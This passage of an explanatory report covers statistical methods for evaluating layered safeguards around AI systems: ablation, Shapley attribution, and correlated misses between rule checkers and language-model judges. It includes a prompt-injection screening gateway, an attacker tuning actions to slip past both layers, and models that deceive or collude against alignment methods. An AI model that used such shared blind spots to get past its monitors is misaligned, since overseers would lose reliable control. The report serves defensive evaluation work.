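| Removed from the full system | 4 / 7 | 7 / 10 | What happens if we switch this layer off? |
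| Average over both orders | 14 / 7.5 | 17 / 10.5 | How should the layers share the credit for the total? |

All of these figures come from the four configurations in the hospital's results table. Readers can also use that table to decide which combination of layers to use, which they can't do from any single row here.

A hospital that already runs both layers and wants to drop one needs the leave-one-out row, including both the failures prevented and the false alarms added. The rule checker prevents 24 failures and raises eight false alarms on its own, but when it runs after the reviewer, it prevents only four more failures and adds seven false alarms. If 1 request in 1,000 is hazardous, that is about 200 false alarms per failure prevented when the checker works alone and about 1,050 when it follows the reviewer. At two minutes per false alarm, a pharmacist would spend about 35 hours on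 false alarms for each additional failure the checker prevents after the reviewer.

Leave-one-out can greatly understate what layers contribute when they duplicate each other. *What Is a Skill Worth?* (2026) tested this on the instruction files that AI agents use. For one pair of redundant instructions, removing either barely affected the score, but removing both caused a clear drop. Someone who read only the leave-one-out results might have deleted both. Leave-one-out overstates contributions when two parts work only together. Suppose a classifier flags suspicious orders and a pharmacist looks only at flagged ones. Removing either loses every catch, so leave-one-out counts the same catches twice.

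### The Shapley average

The last row of the table is the Shapley value, which comes from cooperative game theory. As *Attributing Forecast Gaps to Component Models in Complex Model Suites* (2026) explains, it averages each contributor's marginal contribution over all possible orderings. Let *v*(*S*) be the number of failures that a set of layers *S* prevents, and let *n* be the number of layers. The value for layer *i* is

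Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

where the sum runs over every set *S* that does not include *i*. With two layers, this is the average of the first-place and last-place contributions. For the hospital it amounts to splitting the 20 shared catches equally: the rule checker gets 4 + 10 = 14 and the reviewer gets 7 + 10 = 17.

Shapley values always add up to the total, here 31. The other measures don't always do so. The layers' standalone contributions add up to 51 because they count the 20 shared catches twice, and the leave-one-out contributions add up to 11 because they omit those catches. Two layers that contribute equally in every combination get equal Shapley values, and a layer that never changes the result gets zero. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives an extreme example with three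 fully interchangeable agents, where leave-one-out gives each agent zero and the Shapley value gives each a third of the total.

Epidemiologists face the same problem when several risk factors cause a disease. *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects* describes an example from Eide and Gefeller, in which smoking accounted for 41.2% of chronic cough, and smoking and workplace dust together for 51.2%. If smoking is counted first, dust's share is 10.0%. Eide and Gefeller proposed averaging each factor's share over all orders so that the shares add up to the total. Sequential figures are still useful when the factors have a real order, and *Estimating and displaying population attributable fractions using the R package* suggests them for health measures that a government introduces one at a time.

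A Shapley value does not predict the effect of any decision. For example, switching off the rule checker would add four failures, not 14. *Structural limits of single-barrier reform in algorithmic recourse* treats Shapley values as an allocation, "not as a causal claim". It models eleven barriers that people must pass in turn to get an automated decision corrected. Removing a single barrier helps very little because the others remain, while the Shapley values divide the blame fairly evenly, with no barrier above 11%.

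### Running every combination

With *k* layers there are 2^*k* combinations, so each new layer doubles the number. The hospital can work out the result for every combination from its recorded verdicts, but some systems need a new run for each one, which takes a lot of resources. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) tested eight carefully chosen combinations of its four components instead of all 16. That design can separate each component's average effect from the interactions between pairs, which removing one component at a time cannot do. With many factors, evaluators can estimate the Shapley average from a random sample of orders. *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions* suggests sampling at least 1,000 orders.

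*More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested all 32 combinations of five components that developers add to AI agents, such as planning instructions, memory and access to tools. A small language model answering questions scored 0.233 with tools alone and 0.177 with all five components, averaged over ten runs. Planning had a negative Shapley value, which means that adding it lowered the agent's score on average. A safety layer that rewrites drafts or adds instructions could also make an agent perform worse.

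A layer's contribution also depends on the model. In Liu's experiments, adding a self-checking step to tools lowered the small model's score by 0.072 and raised a larger model's by the same amount. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) added the same guardrail to six models and found gains of 2.8 to 7.7 points. The hospital should therefore measure the layers again if it replaces its drafting model.

Leave-one-out is sometimes good enough. *Agents that Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared it with methods that use many combinations, on teams of four to six AI agents. Leave-one-out was just as effective at finding the agents that the team could not do without, and it cost between 2.2 and 11.9 times less. This is compatible with its failure on redundant parts, because a team can do without an agent that has a working substitute. The paper also tested whether a language model could predict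 what would happen without each agent. On one planning test, the model was wrong in 30% to 52% of cases, mostly because it predicted success when the team failed.

### What 120 cases can show

The rule checker's last-place contribution is 4 of 120 hazardous requests, or 3.3%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 1.3% to 8.3%. The reviewer's is 7 of 120, or 5.8%, with an interval of 2.9% to 11.6%. A report should give these intervals because readers can't derive them from each configuration's failure rate. Treating 9/120 and 5/120 as results from two unrelated tests would give an interval for the difference of −2.6 to 9.2 percentage points, which includes impossible negative values.

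Even the Wilson intervals are valid only if the requests are independent. If the four drafts that only the rule checker caught were four wordings of one scenario, its contribution would be one scenario in 30, with an interval of 0.6% to 16.7%. The Shapley average is uncertain too. Scoring each draft 1 if only the rule checker caught it, ½ if both layers did and 0 otherwise gives an average of 11.7%, with an approximate interval of 7% to 16%.

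The test can't show which layer contributes more. The reviewer leads by three drafts whether we count what each layer catches alone (27 and 24), what each adds to the other (7 and 4), or the average of the two (17 and 14). That lead depends entirely on the 11 drafts that only one layer caught. They split 7 to 4, for which an exact paired test gives *p* = 0.55. If the true difference were three in 120, the hospital would need about 1,150 independent requests for an 80% chance of detecting it.

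The same test is a poor way to decide whether a single layer contributes anything. It tests whether changes are equally likely in both directions, but the hospital's layers can only block stored drafts, so all the changes go in one direction. Assuming the grading is right, a single draft that only the rule checker caught proves that its contribution is above zero. Yet the rule checker's split of 4 to 0 gives *p* = 0.125, which someone might report as "no significant difference".

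If the requests are independent, we can be 95% confident that the rule checker stops harmful drafts that the reviewer misses on at least 1.1% of hazardous requests. The hospital could decide beforehand what minimum contribution would justify the false alarms and check whether the lower bound exceeds it. If the rule checker had stopped no additional harmful drafts in 120 cases, the upper bound on its contribution would still be 2.5%, so that result wouldn't show that it was useless.

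### Two published designs

Huang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety*, added layers in sequence. Their system, DeepResearchGuard, protects AI agents that search the web and write reports. It has separate guards for the user's request, the research plan, the sources and the finished report. They switched these on one at a time, in the order in which the system uses them:

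| Guards switched on | Defence success | Gain | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.41% | | 13.73% |
| Input | 45.06% | 12.65 points | 6.39% |
| Input and plan | 48.43% | 3.37 points | 6.51% |
| Input, plan and research | 50.12% | 1.69 points | 6.75% |
| All four | 53.73% | 3.61 points | 6.51% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that the input guard contributes most. It does in this order, but it came first, and the output guard might have stopped many of the same requests if they had switched it on alone. The table gives no intervals, and the smallest gain, 1.69 points, is at most 14 of the benchmark's 828 requests.

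Reporting over-refusal at every step is a strength of the design because it shows that the first guard halved refusals of harmless requests. A layer that only blocks could not do this, but DeepResearchGuard can also revise a request and pass it on.

Maiorano (2026), in *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, tested layers separately and then together. The study used simulated applications and covered five of the ten security risks listed by the organisation OWASP. A scanner found 40 weaknesses in the application with no defences, 25 in the one with only a filter that refuses suspicious phrases, 6 in the one with only limits on usage, and none in the one with both plus two further controls.

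Testing the filter and the limits separately avoids favoring whichever is applied first, and it shows that they overlap. Of the original 40 findings, the filter alone removed 15. The limits alone removed 34, including all 15 that the filter removed, so adding the filter to the limits would probably have removed nothing more. In that case, the Shapley values for these two layers would be 7.5 for the filter and 26.5 for the limits.

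However, the usage limits blocked some requests only because the scanner sent them so fast that it hit the rate limit, which applies regardless of content. In a second experiment on 60 prompts, Maiorano sent the requests more slowly, and the usage limits blocked none of them. A layer's measured contribution can therefore depend on an incidental feature of the test, such as its speed.

Maiorano repeated each scan ten times with identical results, but all the findings came from the same 17 test probes, and a different 17 could have given different counts. Maiorano acknowledges that the design can't separate interactions between layers from their independent effects, which would require testing every combination of layers.

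Neither study tested the full system with just one layer removed, so the published tables do not directly show the effect of dropping DeepResearchGuard's input guard or Maiorano's phrase filter.

### Deletion and substitution

In the hospital's test, switching off the reviewer is the same as having it approve everything. In a system that sends only some cases to a later layer, evaluators also have to decide what happens to those cases when that layer is off.

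In *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) measured how much this decision matters in BARBICAN, a gateway their research group developed to screen inputs to AI agents for malicious instructions. Early checks settle most inputs and send the borderline ones to a small neural classifier, the arbitrator. The gateway blocks any input the arbitrator labels "malicious". It releases an input labeled "benign" only if further conditions hold, and it blocks anything left unresolved.

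They compared four operations that researchers all report as ablation:

- Deletion switches the layer off.
- Substitution fixes the layer's verdict to a constant and leaves the rest of the system as it was.
- Repair corrects a fault in the layer.
- Transplant puts a different, independently tested classifier in its place.

They ran each operation on the same 25,000 inputs, half of them malicious, after checking that the unmodified gateway reproduced its recorded results exactly:

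| Operation on the arbitrator | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| Deletion, with its inputs treated as allowed | 674 |
| Deletion, with its inputs left unresolved | 135 |
| Deletion, with the gateway's own fallback | 12 |
| Substitution, always "malicious" | 12 |
| Substitution, always "benign" | 140 |
| Repair | 55 |
| Transplant of a stronger classifier | 16 |

The three kinds of deletion give figures that differ by a factor of 56. Most of the largest effect, 674 changes, has nothing to do with the arbitrator's judgement. A conventional ablation table would report this figure, and the arbitrator would look valuable because all but one of the changes made the system worse. Deleting the arbitrator changed the status of 7,453 inputs from "under review" to "allowed", so the gateway's rule of blocking unresolved inputs no longer applied to them. A later check blocked 6,767 of them anyway. The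 other 686 got through, including 12 that the intact gateway had also released.

Replacing the arbitrator's verdict with a constant shows how much the verdict contributes. Always returning "benign" changed 140 decisions, all for the worse. Always returning "malicious" changed 12, all for the better, so the gateway would have done slightly better with this constant than with the arbitrator. The verdict affects the gateway's decision only on these 152 inputs, all of which are malicious.

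### Why routing limits a layer's influence

The result follows from the arbitrator's position. Let *A* be the set of inputs that reach a layer and that a "benign" verdict would release. For any other input that reaches the layer, the system blocks it whatever the verdict. It follows that

- no change to the layer's verdicts can alter more than |*A*| decisions;
- compared with always answering "malicious", the layer can add at most as many correct decisions as there are benign inputs in *A*;
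- compared with the better of the two constant answers, it can add at most the smaller of the numbers of benign and malicious inputs in *A*.

The argument assumes that the layer's verdict on one input does not affect any other input, and that the release conditions depend only on whether the verdict is "malicious" or "benign". For BARBICAN, none of the 152 members of *A* is benign, so even a perfect arbitrator could not have done better than a constant verdict of "malicious".

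Repairing the arbitrator and transplanting a classifier confirmed this. A faulty text-processing setting had made the arbitrator worse than chance. Correcting it made the arbitrator a useful classifier, yet the system got slightly worse, with 48 decisions worsening and seven improving. The repaired arbitrator returned twice as many "benign" verdicts, and most were still wrong because about 97% of the inputs it received were malicious. The transplanted classifier correctly identified 202 benign inputs, but the gateway released none of them. When Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş put the same classifier in an earlier layer, which helps decide where inputs go, it changed 1,015 decisions, improving detection and reducing false alarms.

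They also simulated a cascade of publicly available classifiers, in which about half the inputs reaching the arbitrator were malicious. The arbitrator got 519 more decisions right than the better constant, and deletion and substitution gave similar figures. When they changed the routing so that at least 97% of those inputs were malicious, no arbitrator could have gained more than 80 decisions out of 3,000. The problem therefore depends on the routing and does not affect every cascade. The evidence is still narrow, because BARBICAN is one system and the project's own generator produced about four-fifths of the test inputs.

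The same reasoning applies to the hospital's figures. The rule checker misses 12 harmful drafts, so adding a reviewer could prevent at most 12 further failures, and the current reviewer prevents seven. The reviewer alone misses nine, so adding a rule checker could prevent at most nine further failures, and the current one prevents four.

Replacing a layer's verdicts with a constant can also serve as a routine software check. If the results do not get significantly worse, either the layer is adding little or its verdicts are not reaching the output. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş built an automatic check on this principle and tested it on deliberately introduced faults. It was the only one of three methods that always detected a fault in which the system ignored every "benign" verdict. Monitoring the classifier directly was better at finding faults in the classifier.

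### What reports leave out and should include

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş examined 19 published defences with several layers, including an earlier one of their own. Sixteen papers measured each layer's contribution by removing layers or testing them alone, and one of these tested every combination. Five tried a different model in one of the layers, but none replaced a layer with a constant verdict. Seven of the defences sent only selected inputs to a later layer, and none of the 19 papers reported what share of the inputs reaching a later layer was malicious. Only one fully explained what happened to a layer's inputs after that layer was removed. The 19 papers came from keyword searches, not a systematic review, but omissions this common are unlikely to be due to how the papers were found.

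They ask for three things in any report on a layered defence:

1. For each layer that receives selected traffic, the share of its inputs that are malicious, the number that its "benign" verdict can release, and how many of those are benign.
2. How the evaluators switched the layer off, including whether the system released its inputs, blocked them or sent them elsewhere, and which outcomes count as a block.
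3. A substitution beside every deletion, with the verdict fixed each way in turn, and a transplant if a stronger component exists.

The substitutions take only two extra runs, and none for the hospital's reviewer. Fixing its verdict at "allow" gives 12 failures and 12 false alarms, the same as the rule checker alone. Fixing it at "block" gives no failures and 200 false alarms. The second requirement matters even in this simple system, because if the live assistant withholds every order when the reviewer is unavailable, switching the reviewer off would reduce failures to zero. A report that gave only failures would then make the reviewer look harmful.

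### When the rest of the system adapts

Every measure so far holds the other layers fixed, but the design of one layer may depend on the others. Suppose the hospital's developers told the reviewer to ignore doses because the rule checker handles them. Removing the rule checker would then let through many dosing errors that a reviewer with fuller instructions could have caught. The result would correctly predict what happens if the rule checker fails in the current system, but it would overstate the harm of leaving it out of a redesigned one. To estimate that harm, the developers would have to rewrite the reviewer's instructions and test the new system on fresh cases.

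Parts of a language model can also compensate automatically when another part is removed. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) disabled individual steps in a model's computation and found that later steps made up for much, but not all, of the loss. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) describes later work that finds such backup parts by removing the main ones first and then measuring the effect of removing others. Deletion can also overstate a part's importance, because the remaining parts may receive signals that they never encounter in normal use. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) replaced each part with the constant that did the least damage, and most of the importance that standard methods had assigned to the part usually disappeared.

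A layer can also change what later layers receive. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) tested four defences that protect an AI agent's memory, using five conversations, all harmless. One defence screened each message before the agent stored anything from it. It blocked a single message in three of the five conversations, and accuracy rose by 4.7 points. Bhowmik does not count this as a benefit, because blocking a message changes the memories the agent forms afterwards. Accuracy also changed by up to nine points in one conversation with two defences that never blocked anything. Five conversations are also too few for a significant result at the 5% level if each counts as one unit.

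An earlier version of Bhowmik's study also shows how easily the effect of another change can be mistaken for the effect of a layer. It reported that a filter on retrieved memories reduced accuracy by 4.4 points, but the agents with and without the filter used different models. Running the filtered agent's model without the filter showed that the change of model accounted for 2.9 of the 4.4 points.

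People adapt too. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, had 120 medical students prescribe for fictitious patients, each with one dangerous error in the list of medicines. The students missed 49.1% of the errors when they had no alert system and 8.3% when the system correctly warned them. When the system was on but gave no warning about the error, they missed 77.8%, even though the researchers had told them to check every prescription themselves. (In those cases the system also gave a false warning about a safe medicine, which may have distracted them.)

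Suppose an alert system missed a third of errors, as the hospital's rule checker does. If the students stayed as watchful as they were without alerts, they would miss about 22% of errors overall. At the rates Lyell and colleagues measured, they would miss about 31%. The hospital can't measure this difference by replaying stored drafts. It would have to give clinicians the drafts that each configuration releases and record how many of the remaining errors they catch.

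## Whether the layers fail together

The hospital's two layers each miss some harmful drafts, and patients' safety depends on how often both miss the same one. Many safety arguments use the product of the layers' miss rates instead of a direct measurement of this. In *CivicShield*, a seven-layer design for government chatbots, Patil (2026) describes the chance of an attack getting past every layer as "the product of each layer's individual failure probability". Patil also argues that most of the benefit remains when the layers' failures are somewhat correlated. When Patil tested four of the layers together in simulation, they detected 72.9% of the adversarial scenarios.

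Multiplying the layers' miss rates produces a much stronger claim than a small test could support directly. If each of two layers stopped all of 120 harmful drafts, the 95% upper bound on each miss rate would be 2.5%, and the product of the two bounds would be 0.06%. Supporting that figure directly would take nearly 5,000 harmful drafts with no misses.

### The multiplication argument

The argument has three premises:

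1. The system fails only when every layer misses. This is true of the hospital's assistant because either layer can block a draft. It is false for a cascade in which one layer can clear a case before the others receive it.
2. The evaluators know each layer's miss rate on the kind of harmful output it will receive in use.
3. The layers miss independently, so a draft that one layer has missed is no more likely than any other harmful draft to get past the next.

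If all three hold, the joint miss rate is the product of the separate miss rates. The rule checker missed 12 of the 36 harmful drafts (33.3%) and the reviewer missed 9 (25.0%). The product is 8.3%, or 3 drafts, but both layers missed the same 5.

The rates have to be shares of harmful drafts. Multiplying the failure rates from the hospital's results table, 10% and 7.5% of hazardous requests, would predict 0.9 failures in 120 requests. Five failures would then look like strong evidence that the layers fail together. Most of the gap between 0.9 and five exists only because neither layer can miss anything on the 84 requests where the model avoided harm by itself.

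### An exact formula, and limits that need no assumption

For two layers that judge the same outputs, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give a formula that holds whether or not the layers are independent:

joint miss rate = *p*₁*p*₂ + *φ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the miss rates, and *φ* (phi) is the correlation between the two layers' misses. *φ* is zero if the misses are independent, positive if the layers tend to miss the same outputs, and negative if they tend to miss different ones. For the hospital, 0.139 = 0.083 + *φ* × 0.204, so *φ* is 0.27.

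The formula can't replace a joint test, because evaluators need the joint miss rate to calculate *φ*. They also need both layers' verdicts on the same outputs, which the hospital has. If the second layer receives only what the first lets through, evaluators can count the joint misses but can't calculate *φ*, because they don't know what the second layer would have done with the outputs the first one blocked.

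Evaluators who have only the separate miss rates can still set limits on the joint rate. It can't be higher than the smaller of the two miss rates, and it can't be lower than *p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1, or zero if that is negative. For the hospital, the number of joint misses had to be between 0 and 9. With any number of layers, the system's miss rate is at most that of its best layer, and this is the strongest claim a vendor can safely make if it has tested its layers separately on the same kind of output.

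These limits also restrict *φ*, which can reach 1 only if the two miss rates are equal. If *p*₁ is the smaller, the highest possible value is

√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₂) / (*p*₂(1 − *p*₁)))

The maximum possible *φ* for the hospital is 0.82, so its *φ* of 0.27 is about a third of the maximum. A report that compares several pairs of layers should give the maximum for each pair.

Overlap between layers increases misses but reduces the total number of false alarms, because one layer is enough to raise a false alarm. Ideally, two layers would share their false alarms but not their misses. The rule checker adds 8 false alarms to the model's own refusals, and the reviewer adds 11. Together they could add as few as 11, if the reviewer raised all the same false alarms as the rule checker, or as many as 19, if they shared none. They add 18, so they share only one.

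### What 36 harmful drafts can show

The rule checker misses 33% of all harmful drafts but 56% (5 of 9) of those the reviewer misses. This may indicate a shared weakness, but 36 drafts are too few to establish or refute independence. The 95% Wilson interval for the joint miss rate (5 of 36) is 6.1% to 28.7%. It includes both 8.3%, the rate expected if the layers failed independently, and 25%, the rate if the rule checker missed everything the reviewer missed.

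That comparison treats the predicted 8.3% as exact, although it comes from the same 36 drafts. Fisher's exact test avoids this problem by taking the two miss counts, 12 and 9, as fixed. If the misses fell at random among the 36 drafts, at least 5 would coincide 11% of the time. The test still assumes the drafts are unrelated, but the five joint misses came from only three scenarios.

If the true correlation were 0.27, the hospital would need about 106 independent harmful drafts for an 80% chance of detecting it. At the present rate, the model would have to answer about 350 hazardous requests to produce that many.

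Pharmacists could plant errors in drafts to get more cases with little effort. However, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) explains why planted errors could make the reviewer look better than it is. If the reviewer resembles the model that writes the drafts, it may be especially likely to overlook that model's mistakes. Ghanem proposes dividing the reviewer's miss rate on the model's own errors by its miss rate on errors from an independent source. If the hospital's reviewer missed 25% of the model's harmful drafts and 10% of errors that pharmacists planted, the ratio would be 2.5. A ratio of 1 would suggest that the reviewer is no more likely to miss the model's errors than independent ones.

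### Why separately built safeguards fail together

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program without communicating, and the system runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. The expected benefit depends on the versions failing independently, an assumption software engineers have argued about for decades.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version first had to pass 200 test cases. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted version.

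Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if the programs failed independently. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed. A test of 120 inputs would have had only about a 14% chance of including any of these 1,255 inputs.

The programmers had made similar mistakes in the same difficult places. Some forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. This mistake caused 231 failures in one version and 37 in another, and the first version failed every time the second did. Working at different universities didn't prevent such overlaps. In a follow-up paper, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in how programmers work would do little to reduce them. Some supporters of N-version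 programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. It used 23 language models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the initial test. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with a predicted 115. Many of the faulty programs, written by different agents in different languages, drew a circle through three points where the task called for the smallest circle that contains them.

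Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown that such coincidences need no communication between programmers. For each input, they consider the share of all possible programmers who would get it wrong, which serves as a measure of its difficulty. The chance that two randomly chosen programs both fail is the average of the squared difficulty:

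joint failure rate = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

The programs fail independently only if every input is equally difficult. Suppose the hospital used two reviewer models, each missing 5% of the easier half of harmful drafts and 45% of the harder half. Each model would miss 25% overall, so if they failed independently, 6.3% of harmful drafts would get past both. The actual rate would be (0.05² + 0.45²)/2, or 10.3%, even if the models' errors on any particular draft were unrelated.

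The result changes if different drafts are difficult for different layers. Ghanem replaces the variance with the covariance between the two layers' difficulties, which can be negative. Suppose half the harmful drafts contain a wrong dose and half ignore something in the patient's history. If the rule checker missed 10% of the dosing errors and 60% of the others, and the reviewer missed 40% and 10%, multiplying their overall miss rates (35% and 25%) would predict a joint rate of 8.8%, but the actual rate would be 5%. This is the best argument for combining layers that work in different ways.

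### Shared causes and the beta factor

Two layers can also fail together when something they both depend on fails. If a patient's record lacks a kidney test, neither of the hospital's layers can take the result into account. Rausand and Lundteigen explain in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* that shared causes can undo the benefit of redundancy. The nuclear industry has led the work on modelling these causes, beginning with a reactor safety study in 1975.

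Engineers often use the beta factor, which also appears in the international safety standard IEC 61508. It is the share of a component's failures that come from causes affecting all the redundant components at once. If *k* similar layers each have a miss rate of *p*, the joint miss rate is approximately

*βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)^*k*

With a miss rate of 10% and a *β* of 10%, two layers jointly miss 1.8% of harmful outputs, compared with 1% if they failed independently. Five layers still jointly miss 1.0%, compared with 0.001% under independence. Adding layers of the same kind can't bring the rate below *βp*, because they don't remove the shared causes. The hospital has too few joint misses to estimate *β*, but it can look for shared causes by listing what both layers rely on.

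Independence between layers is hardest to test when failures are very rare, which is also when people most want to assume it. If two layers each miss one harmful output in 10,000 and their failures are independent, both would miss the same output about once in 100 million. Confirming that rate would take about 300 million cases with no joint miss, and a test that large would measure the joint miss rate directly, without assuming independence. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments can't justify the assumption for extremely reliable software, and that the other arguments for it are too weak to make it an axiom.

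### Rules and model judges compared

Yang measured joint misses across five layers, using 1,119 labelled actions by AI agents (such as deleting a database) from three collections. The layers should have blocked 560 of the actions. One layer was a set of 174 rules that look for patterns in the text of an action. The other four were language models used as judges, one from OpenAI and three from Anthropic.

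Multiplying the individual miss rates predicted the joint miss rate well for some pairs. The rule layer missed 13.4% of the dangerous actions and one judge missed 10.5%, so the predicted joint miss rate was 1.4%. The actual rate was 1.3% (7 of 560). But two judges that each missed 10.5% had a joint miss rate of 5.2% (29 of 560), almost five times the predicted 1.1%.

To compare pairs with different miss rates, Yang calculates how many independent layers would produce the observed joint rate, if each missed as much as the pair's typical layer. Yang calls these "multiplication-equivalent layers":

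ln(joint miss rate) / ln(*g*)

Here *g* is the geometric mean of the layers' miss rates, which for two layers is √(*p*₁*p*₂). Two independent layers score 2. If two layers each miss 10% of harmful outputs and score 1.3, they jointly miss 5% instead of the 1% that independent layers would miss.

A pair's score is lowest when the weaker layer misses everything the better one misses. Evaluators calculate this floor by using the better layer's miss rate as the joint miss rate. The floor is 1 if the layers are equally accurate and higher if they aren't. The hospital's pair scores 1.59 with a floor of 1.12, so it is about halfway between complete overlap and independence. The Wilson interval for its joint miss rate corresponds to scores from about 1.0 to 2.3, which include both complete overlap and independence.

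Yang's pairs fell into two groups. These figures count a referral to a human as a miss:

| Pairs | Median *φ* | Equivalent layers | Floors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges (6 pairs) | 0.43 | 1.22 to 1.44 | 1.02 to 1.17 |
| Rule layer and a judge (4 pairs) | 0.01 | 1.86 to 2.09 | 1.01 to 1.09 |

All six correlations between judges were statistically significant, but none of the four between the rules and a judge was. The four judges together were equivalent to only 1.65 layers. Using judges from different companies hardly helped. Yang later added a judge from DeepSeek, and pairing it with each of the other judges was equivalent to between 1.26 and 1.34 layers.

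Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found a similar overlap among nine language models that voted on how pairs of sentences relate. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so the formula for effective sample size gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.

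Part of the overlap between Yang's judges arises because some actions are difficult for any judge, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. Yang's estimates of this part ranged from 32% to 62% of the excess joint misses, depending on how the study measured difficulty and counted referrals. The remaining excess doesn't prove that the judges share a particular flaw.

A layer's own miss rate did not predict how many actions it would catch that the other layers had missed. Extra rules for cloud security cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but they caught nothing that any combination of three judges had missed. Yang also added either the original rule layer or the fourth judge to each combination of three judges. Across the four combinations, the rule layer caught 86 actions that the three judges had missed, and the fourth judge caught 22.

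### How far Yang's results go

The rule layer can miss many dangerous actions despite its near-zero correlation with the other layer. It missed 6.1% of those in the largest collection, but its developers had added rules after seeing failures there. On a collection about cloud systems and other areas the rules weren't designed for, it missed 52.9% (46 of 87). Even if the layers were perfectly independent, it would let through about half of the dangerous actions the other layer missed in that collection. Multiplying the layers' miss rates using 6.1% would understate the joint miss rate there almost ninefold, because the argument's second premise would be false.

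Yang did not establish that the rules and the judges are independent. The study's main equivalence test required that a miss by one layer change the odds of a miss by the other by less than a factor of two, and no pair passed. For one pair, the interval for the odds ratio ran from about a third to ten. All four pairs passed a looser test, but Yang rejected it as too weak because two judges whose misses clearly overlapped also passed. The study's 560 dangerous actions were too few to establish independence, so the hospital's 36 harmful drafts will be too few as well.

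The contrast between the two kinds of pair is clear only when Yang combines all three collections. Within each collection, the rule pairs scored higher, but the intervals overlapped. Every layer missed most of the 558 risky command-line snippets from another research team, and on these the rule pairs were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence.

Counting referrals as catches changed five conclusions, all in favour of the judge from OpenAI, which referred the most actions. It then seemed to catch 21 actions that the other three judges had all missed, but eight of those were referrals. Its correlations with the other judges also looked much weaker, and the apparent advantage of mixing judges from different companies was about twice as large.

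Yang requested Claude Opus 5 as one of the judges, but the provider served Opus 4.8 for 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those, the only sign was the model name logged with each response. The substitution affected 79% of the dangerous actions in the cloud collection and 32% in the rule developers' own benchmark. Yang had planned to analyse only the version that served most batches, but this would have left 279 of the 560 actions, so the main analysis uses both versions. Yang also reports them separately, and the rule layer had almost no correlation with either version.

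The overall pattern held when the test was repeated with fixed versions. One judge, now an older version, missed 21 dangerous actions instead of 95, but the misses still overlapped heavily between pairs of judges and still didn't in the rule pairs. Correlations between layers may therefore be more stable than the layers' miss rates, though a hospital should retest both after an update.

Nobody in the study tried to defeat the layers. An attacker who knows the rules can write a dangerous action that matches none of them, then adjust the wording until the judge accepts it too. Yang warns that a score near 2 offers no assurance against someone looking for actions that both layers miss. The hospital's test has the same limit because its requests were made in good faith.

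### Looking for shared weaknesses without test data

When failures are too rare or too far in the future to count, researchers can at least compare the conditions under which each safeguard would fail. Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, do this for methods of making advanced AI systems safe. To show why this matters, they consider ten methods that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together one time in ten billion if the failures are independent, but one time in ten if they are perfectly correlated.

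Dung and Mai compare seven methods against seven conditions under which they might fail, such as sudden jumps in AI ability, collusion between AI systems, and models that only pretend to share human goals. Training on human ratings, training on AI ratings, and having a weaker model supervise a stronger one all fit easily into current practice, but all three are vulnerable to the same five conditions. Six of the seven methods could fail if a model behaves well in training but generalises dangerously to new situations.

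Some methods complement each other better, such as having two AI systems debate in front of a human judge and controlling a model by altering its internal activations. A model that is pretending might defeat control through activations, but debate could expose it. Altering activations avoids several weaknesses of debate, including collusion. Dung and Mai conclude that research should often favour a method with unusual weaknesses over a more reliable one that fails in the same conditions as the rest.

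The paper describes the analysis as exploratory, and the grid's entries are judgements, not measurements. Two methods that share a vulnerability may still fail on different occasions, so the grid can't supply a value for *φ*. Some entries are also debatable. For example, the grid marks one method as not vulnerable to deception or collusion, but according to the text it may be prone to both.

The hospital could draw up a similar grid for its layers. A missing kidney test would affect both the rule checker and the reviewer, a drug too new for the database would affect only the rule checker, and a misleading sentence in a doctor's request might affect only the reviewer. The hospital could then add scenarios to its next test for the problems that affect both layers.

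### Why correlated layers can still be worth having

A second layer helps whenever it stops something the first one misses. If the hospital's layers were independent, the reviewer would have caught 9 of the 12 harmful drafts that the rule checker missed. Overlap between the layers' failures reduced that to 7, but adding the reviewer still cut the misses from 12 to 5.

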